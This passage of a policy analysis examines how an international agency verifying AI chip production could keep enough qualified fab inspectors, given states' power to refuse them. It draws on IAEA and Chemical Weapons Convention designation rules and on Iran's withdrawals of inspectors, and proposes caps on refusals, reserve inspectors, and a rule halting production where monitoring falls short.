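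If each specialist spent ten working days a year on this and each generalist three, the total would be 451 days, or about what two inspectors work in a year. Specialists' knowledge would go out of date more slowly, but ten days a year can't replace daily work in a fab, which is another reason to limit specialists' terms.

### Signs of declining competence

An inspectorate can lose competence without anyone noticing, because an inspector who misses a violation writes the same clean report as one who visited a compliant fab. Headcount is a poor measure of competence, since the agency can fill every post and still have nobody who understands the newest manufacturing process.

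The time since specialists last worked in a fab would be more useful. With staggered seven-year terms, it should average about three and a half years, plus any gap before they joined. An average above five years would mean the typical specialist was about two process generations behind. The agency should also count the subjects, such as EUV light sources or memory processes, that only one of its inspectors understands. A post that attracts only one qualified candidate, or a growing number of exceptions to the term limit, would be an early warning, as it was at the OPCW.

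Inspectors' own reports can also help show whether they still understand what they see. When a fab introduces a new process, its repairs, rework and test wafers all increase, so inspectors should have more questions. If they ask fewer, they may no longer be following the work. Headquarters could also track how often a second specialist, reading the same records, disagrees with the first. A high rate would suggest that someone's judgement is poor, and a rate of zero would suggest that the second specialist has stopped checking.

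Repeating the mock inspection would give the best evidence. Every inspector could take a short version every two years, and those who scored below 80% would return to training. The agency could also arrange with a few fabs to plant a discrepancy before a real inspection, without telling the inspectors. People often do worse when they don't know they are being tested. In 2015, American investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 undercover tests, according to ABC News, though the screeners had all completed official training.

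## Getting inspectors accepted by the states they inspect

Even an inspector who has passed every test cannot work in a country until its government accepts them by name, a procedure called designation. The government can also withdraw its acceptance later. Since 2006 Iran has refused or withdrawn designation for more than 40 IAEA inspectors, most of them from Western countries. A chip agency with 28 specialists could not cope with refusals on that scale.

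### How designation works

The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1972 standard agreement with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the agreement, the IAEA's director general writes to the state with an official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, the director general may designate the official as an inspector for that state. If it objects, the IAEA must propose someone else. The state can also object at any later time, without giving a reason, and the IAEA then withdraws the designation at once.

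The only check on this veto is that the IAEA's director general can refer repeated refusals that would impede inspections to the agency's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, for "appropriate action". The agreement doesn't define how many refusals count as repeated or what action would be appropriate.

A state that took the full 30 days each time and refused three candidates in a row would keep a post empty for 90 days, about as long as a wafer spends in production. A chip agency could avoid this by proposing several people at once. It could also copy a clause in INFCIRC/153 under which the IAEA designates inspectors temporarily if it and the state can't agree on names in time for the first inspections.

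The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, reverses the default. The IAEA notifies the state that the Board has approved an inspector, and the inspector counts as designated unless the state objects within three months. The protocol was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025, including China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Iran signed it in 2003 but has never brought it into force.

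Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the convention's secretariat sends a list of all its inspectors to every member state. Each person on the list counts as designated unless the state objects in writing within 30 days.

| | INFCIRC/153 | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 30 days | Three months | 30 days |
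| If the state doesn't reply | Not designated | Designated | Designated |
| When a later objection takes effect | At once | At once | After 30 days |
| Deadline for visas | "As quickly as possible" | One month | 30 days |
| Minimum length of visas | None | One year | Two years |

Two other rules in the convention would be useful to a chip agency. Once a state has notice of an inspection, it can't ask the secretariat to remove anyone from the team. A state must also accept enough inspectors for the secretariat to rotate them, although the convention gives no number.

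A third rule requires both members to accept the inspectors when one member's facility is on the other's territory. Copying this rule too broadly would be a mistake. If a chip agreement applied it to facilities owned by companies, inspectors at Samsung's fab in China would need approval from both South Korea and China, and inspectors at TSMC's fabs in Arizona would need approval from both the United States and Taiwan.

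### Visas and home countries

A state can also accept an inspector and then keep them out by not issuing a visa. In 2023 a group of governments complained that Iran was denying visas to IAEA officials as well as withdrawing designations, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*. Inspectors can't make unannounced visits if they have to apply for a visa each time, so a chip agreement should require states to issue a multiple-entry visa as soon as they accept an inspector. China could exclude Taiwanese inspectors without refusing a designation, because it doesn't recognise Taiwanese passports and admits their holders on a permit that it issues itself. The agreement could treat any visa or permit that is more than 30 days late as a refusal.

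INFCIRC/153 doesn't bar inspectors from working in their own countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention does so only for challenge inspections, which one member requests on another's territory and which nationals of either state can't join. Local inspectors would speak the language and might know the fabs well. But their home government has more power over them than any other state does, because it can prosecute them when they leave the agency or pressure their families. Other governments would also find it hard to believe a Chinese inspector who cleared a Chinese fab, or an American who cleared one in Arizona. A chip agency should therefore not assign specialists to fabs in their own countries, though they could still review records from fabs elsewhere.

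### Iran's refusals

In December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran for refusing to stop enriching uranium. On 16 January 2007 Iran asked the IAEA to withdraw the designations of 38 inspectors, who were French, British, German and Canadian nationals according to *Two Can Play at This Game* (Lewis, 2007). An Iranian diplomat quoted in IRNA's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors from Nations in Support of UNSC Resolution* (2007) said inspectors from countries that supported the sanctions would stay banned until those countries changed their policy.

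The diplomat also accused a Belgian inspector, whom Iran had already asked the IAEA to remove, of leaking confidential information to other countries and the media. But the 38 inspectors lost their designations because of what their governments had done. According to The New York Sun's *Iran Bars 38 Nuclear Inspectors From Entering*, Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, defended the ban by saying that Iran had legally chosen inspectors from a long list. The diplomat said the IAEA had proposed more than 200 names. The agency confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* (Fleming, 2007) that it still had enough inspectors to do its work.

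The next dispute was about what inspectors had reported. In May 2010 the IAEA reported that inspectors had heard in January about Iranian research on pyroprocessing, a method that can produce uranium metal, and that the equipment was gone by April. Iran denied doing such research or moving anything. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010), Iran warned on 3 June that if confidential information reached the media, it would withdraw the designation of the inspectors concerned. A week later it objected to two inspectors who had recently worked in Iran, citing "false and wrong statements" in the May report. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano (Excerpts)*, Amano stood by them and called them very knowledgeable.

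The governments on the Board disagreed about whether Iran had broken any rule, according to Crail's *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report*. The American ambassador wanted the Board to take up the refusals, arguing that no state had previously banned inspectors "because they report accurately". The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 118 developing countries that includes Iran, replied that a state doesn't have to justify its refusals. Iran's ambassador pointed out that Iran had accepted 150 inspectors, of whom about ten were usually at work there. A former IAEA official thought arbitrators would be unlikely to find the refusals illegal.

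AP (2010) reported that Iran had banned more than 40 inspectors in the four years to September 2010. Iran had also accepted five new ones that year, so it was still letting the IAEA replace some of those it refused. The 2010 refusals set a worse example than the much larger ban of 2007, which was based on nationality, because an inspector can avoid that kind of refusal by leaving awkward observations out of a report. There is no sign that IAEA inspectors did so, but the temptation would be greater for a fab specialist whose job depended on access to a few countries.

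Iran cancelled another inspector's accreditation in 2019, claiming that the inspector had set off an explosives alarm at the Natanz enrichment plant. The IAEA disputed Iran's account.

At an IAEA Board meeting in September 2023, the United States, Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to cooperate and threatened a new resolution. Within days, Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors. It had removed another shortly before. The IAEA calculated it had lost about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. A diplomat in Vienna said Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors and that there were already no American or British ones, according to Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023).

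Iran's foreign ministry called excluding the inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the four governments, according to AFP's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Iran therefore seems to have chosen the inspectors mainly by nationality, but the IAEA lost enrichment experts. A ban on French and German nationals was likely to remove people who understood centrifuges, because France and Germany are among the few countries with their own enrichment plants.

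IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the withdrawals but condemned them as disproportionate and unprecedented. In November he called them a "very serious blow" (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023). The Board took no action at its meeting that month (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*).

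The Board did not call on Iran to reverse the withdrawals until June 2024, nine months after they were made. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records what followed. Later that month, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, told Grossi that Iran's position had not changed. When Grossi visited Tehran in November, Iran provisionally agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors. A week later the Board passed another resolution criticising Iran. The IAEA proposed the four inspectors on 12 December, and Iran rejected them on 16 December, saying that events before the Board's meeting had undermined its joint efforts with the agency.

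Iran defended the withdrawals in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a note the IAEA circulated at Iran's request. Iran described them as a sovereign right and as trivial compared with the many inspectors it had accepted. It also said it was ready to accept new inspectors, though it had refused four less than six months earlier.

### Refused inspectors and lost access

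The refusals made inspections worse but did not stop them. In December 2024, the month it rejected the four inspectors, Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive checks at its Fordow enrichment plant, where it had sharply increased production of uranium enriched to 60%. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium, of which the agency's remaining inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, or 98%.

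Those inspectors could evidently still weigh and count declared material. The experts' absence would matter more when inspectors had to judge whether a plant's declared output was believable or how Iran might rearrange its cascades. The IAEA called the damage to its work direct and serious, but neither its 2023 statement nor its 2025 report describes a check it could no longer make. Outsiders therefore can't measure the loss, and the IAEA may not be able to either.

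The IAEA lost access to most Iranian facilities for other reasons. Since February 2021, Iran had kept inspectors of every nationality out of the workshops that make centrifuge parts. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement reached in Cairo in September set out procedures for inspections, but Iran declared it void on 20 November.

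Inspectors did return to some places in between. Iran (2026) says it approved the IAEA's requests to visit facilities that had escaped attack. It also counts at least 17 waves of attacks on its nuclear sites between June 2025 and April 2026. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped all field work. Field work resumed only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which inspectors visited from 1 to 3 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* also describes almost all safeguards work in Iran as having stopped since the February attacks.

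On 8 June Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge at the facilities attacked a year earlier, according to the IAEA (2026). Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. The agency could no longer account for Iran's 60% enriched uranium, and would have faced this problem even if Iran had accepted every inspector the agency proposed.

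The best evidence on the effect of refusing inspectors alone comes from the 21 months between September 2023 and June 2025, when the IAEA could visit Iran's enrichment plants but could not send some of its best experts. If Iran reopened all its plants now, the agency would probably need those experts more than it did then. Inspectors would have to reconstruct what had happened to the centrifuges and the uranium, which takes more judgement than checking a stock the agency has monitored for years.

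### Seven specialists for China

A chip agency would start with far fewer people than the 150 inspectors Iran had accepted in 2010. Suppose it has 28 specialists: six Taiwanese, five South Koreans, five Americans, four Japanese, three Dutch, three Chinese and two others. These numbers are invented, and include fewer Chinese specialists than the eight in the earlier example. Suppose that China refuses everyone from Taiwan, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, that the United States and Taiwan refuse only Chinese nationals, and that no one inspects their own country.

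| Host | Refused | Own nationals | Specialists left |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18 | 3 | 7 |
| United States | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 3 | 6 | 19 |

Seven specialists, each working 51 field days a year, could provide 357 days in China. Each fab needs 24 specialist days a year, because it gets six visits and each takes one specialist away for four days. The seven could cover almost 15 fabs, but only if they inspected nowhere else and lost no days to illness. Covering 20 fabs in China would take nine or ten specialists.

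The seven would also have the wrong mix of skills. Five are South Korean, and many of them would probably have worked for Samsung or SK Hynix, which have their own fabs in China. If the agency let chipmakers object to inspectors who had worked for rivals, as some chipmakers would want, former Samsung engineers couldn't enter SMIC's fabs. Refusing Dutch and Japanese nationals would remove many of the people who have worked for scanner makers. In the worst case, the agency would be left with the two specialists from other countries, who might both be process engineers.

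If the United States refused Chinese nationals, it would exclude only three specialists, so its fabs would still get enough visits. But China would have no engineer of its own at any fab in Arizona or Taiwan, where many of the world's most advanced chips are made, and would have to rely on reports by people from countries it doesn't trust. American refusals would therefore harm the inspections less than Chinese refusals would, but could harm confidence in the agreement just as much.

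### Why states want a veto

Governments have good reasons to want to choose who enters their most sensitive factories. In its June 2025 note to the IAEA, Iran complained that the agency was relying on information from Israel, which Iran accused of sabotage and of killing its nuclear scientists. Ten days later, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. This doesn't show that any inspector helped choose the targets. But a government in that position can't examine the agency's personnel files, and it has some reason not to assume that inspectors are independent, because the United States eavesdropped in Iraq during UNSCOM's inspections.

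Governments want to be able to refuse inspectors before they enter a fab, because expelling one who has leaked process data doesn't undo the leak. To compare the fab with its declared design, inspectors also have to learn where the power, gases and purified water come in, and a saboteur could use this knowledge to stop production for months.

The United States would want a veto over individual inspectors as much as China would. It would not want to admit a Chinese engineer who had worked for the Chinese military, even if the agency trusted the engineer's integrity. The states an agreement needs would probably not sign it without some right to refuse inspectors.

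A veto based on nationality offers weak protection against spying, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit an inspector of any nationality, usually without the host knowing. Other protections apply to all inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the state's officials can accompany inspectors, and the state can ask the IAEA to examine sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of taking it away. The Additional Protocol also allows managed access, under which the state and the agency agree how to shield commercial secrets during a visit. These measures wouldn't prevent every leak, but they let the agency keep experts whom a nationality veto would exclude.

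### Limiting refusals

The simplest remedy is to cap refusals. If each state could refuse at most six of the 28 specialists, China would still have to accept at least 19 of the 25 who are not Chinese. It would probably use all six refusals on the Taiwanese and would then have to admit the Americans. But the United States could still refuse all three Chinese specialists, and China would notice that a seemingly equal cap limited only its own choices.

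A fairer rule would cap refusals by nationality, so that no state could refuse more than half of the specialists from any one country, rounded down. China could then refuse three Taiwanese, two Americans, two Japanese and one Dutch specialist, leaving 17. The United States could refuse one Chinese specialist, leaving 22. Both states would have to admit people they would rather keep out, so negotiators might find it harder to get them to accept this rule than the simple cap.

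Iran's withdrawals in 2023 show that a small number of refusals can do serious damage if they exclude key experts. The agreement should also limit refusals within each skill, so that a state couldn't remove, for example, every inspector who understands EUV light sources. This limit should count everyone the state is currently refusing, including people it had previously accepted. Otherwise a state could refuse a few experts each year until none were left.

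Requiring a reason for each refusal would do little by itself. Iran had no duty to give reasons but usually did, and the IAEA could not overrule its refusals. A list of permitted reasons would be more useful. It could include work for an intelligence service or the military, a financial interest in the fab, and a proven breach of confidentiality. It would exclude the policies of the inspector's government and the contents of an accurate report. It would also rule out removing inspectors whenever information leaks, as Iran threatened to do in 2010, since IAEA reports go to every government on the Board and any of them could pass one to a journalist.

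Someone, such as a small panel sworn to secrecy, would have to judge a state's reasons for refusing an inspector. But a state that suspected an inspector of spying would rarely want to reveal how it knew, even to such a panel. The state could therefore be allowed to refuse without giving a reason, and only these unexplained refusals would count towards its cap. Refusals it justified to the panel's satisfaction would not. Governments would keep a veto for the cases that worry them most, but would find it hard to use against whole nationalities.

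Sending the whole list of inspectors to every state, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, would save time and stop governments from blocking people by not replying. It wouldn't prevent mass refusals, because China could strike 18 names from the list within the 30 days allowed for objections. The convention's 30-day delay before a later objection takes effect would help more, but for fabs it should be three months. A specialist whose awkward questions led the host to object could then keep inspecting until any wafers already in production were finished.

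Reserves are the remedy that an agency could adopt without anyone's permission. Chinese fabs don't have EUV scanners, so specialists for China need not know them. The agency could hire six more engineers with DUV experience from countries such as Germany, France, Singapore and Malaysia. At the P-4 salary used earlier, they would cost

6 × $147,082 = $882,492 a year,

and the number of specialists available for China would rise from seven to 13. Such engineers are much easier to find than EUV specialists. But a long list can also make refusals look harmless. Iran's ambassador used the 150 accepted inspectors to argue that two more or fewer made no difference, although those two knew Iran's programme especially well.

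Reciprocity might work better between the United States and China than it could have with Iran. The countries whose inspectors Iran refused could not retaliate by barring Iranian inspectors, because Iran had little need to inspect them. But China and the United States would each want its own engineers on teams in the other's fabs. They could agree that China would admit three Americans in return for the United States admitting all three Chinese specialists. China would then have ten specialists available and the United States 23. But one refusal could set off others. If China barred the three Americans after a quarrel, the United States would bar the three Chinese specialists, and both countries would be back where they started, with less trust in the agency.

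These rules need a consequence for states that break them. The IAEA's Board took nine months to ask Iran to reverse its withdrawals, and Iran ignored the request. A chip agency's council might do no better. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the Executive Council's only initial members, so either could probably block action when it refused inspectors.

An automatic rule would avoid this. The draft already requires AI chip production to stop wherever monitoring is not in place. The agreement could add that monitoring counts as in place only if the host has accepted enough specialists for the required visits. If China had 20 fabs making AI chips and accepted only seven specialists, who can fully cover only 14 fabs, it would have to stop production at the other six. It could restart them at any time by accepting more specialists. Iran's enrichment plants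 kept running no matter how many inspectors Iran refused.

The agency could abuse such a rule by proposing only candidates it knew a state would reject, so the agreement would have to require a mixed list with enough specialists from countries that belong to neither camp. A state could also keep its fabs running anyway, but the other members would see that it was breaking the agreement. They might never find out if it instead quietly removed the few inspectors able to catch it.
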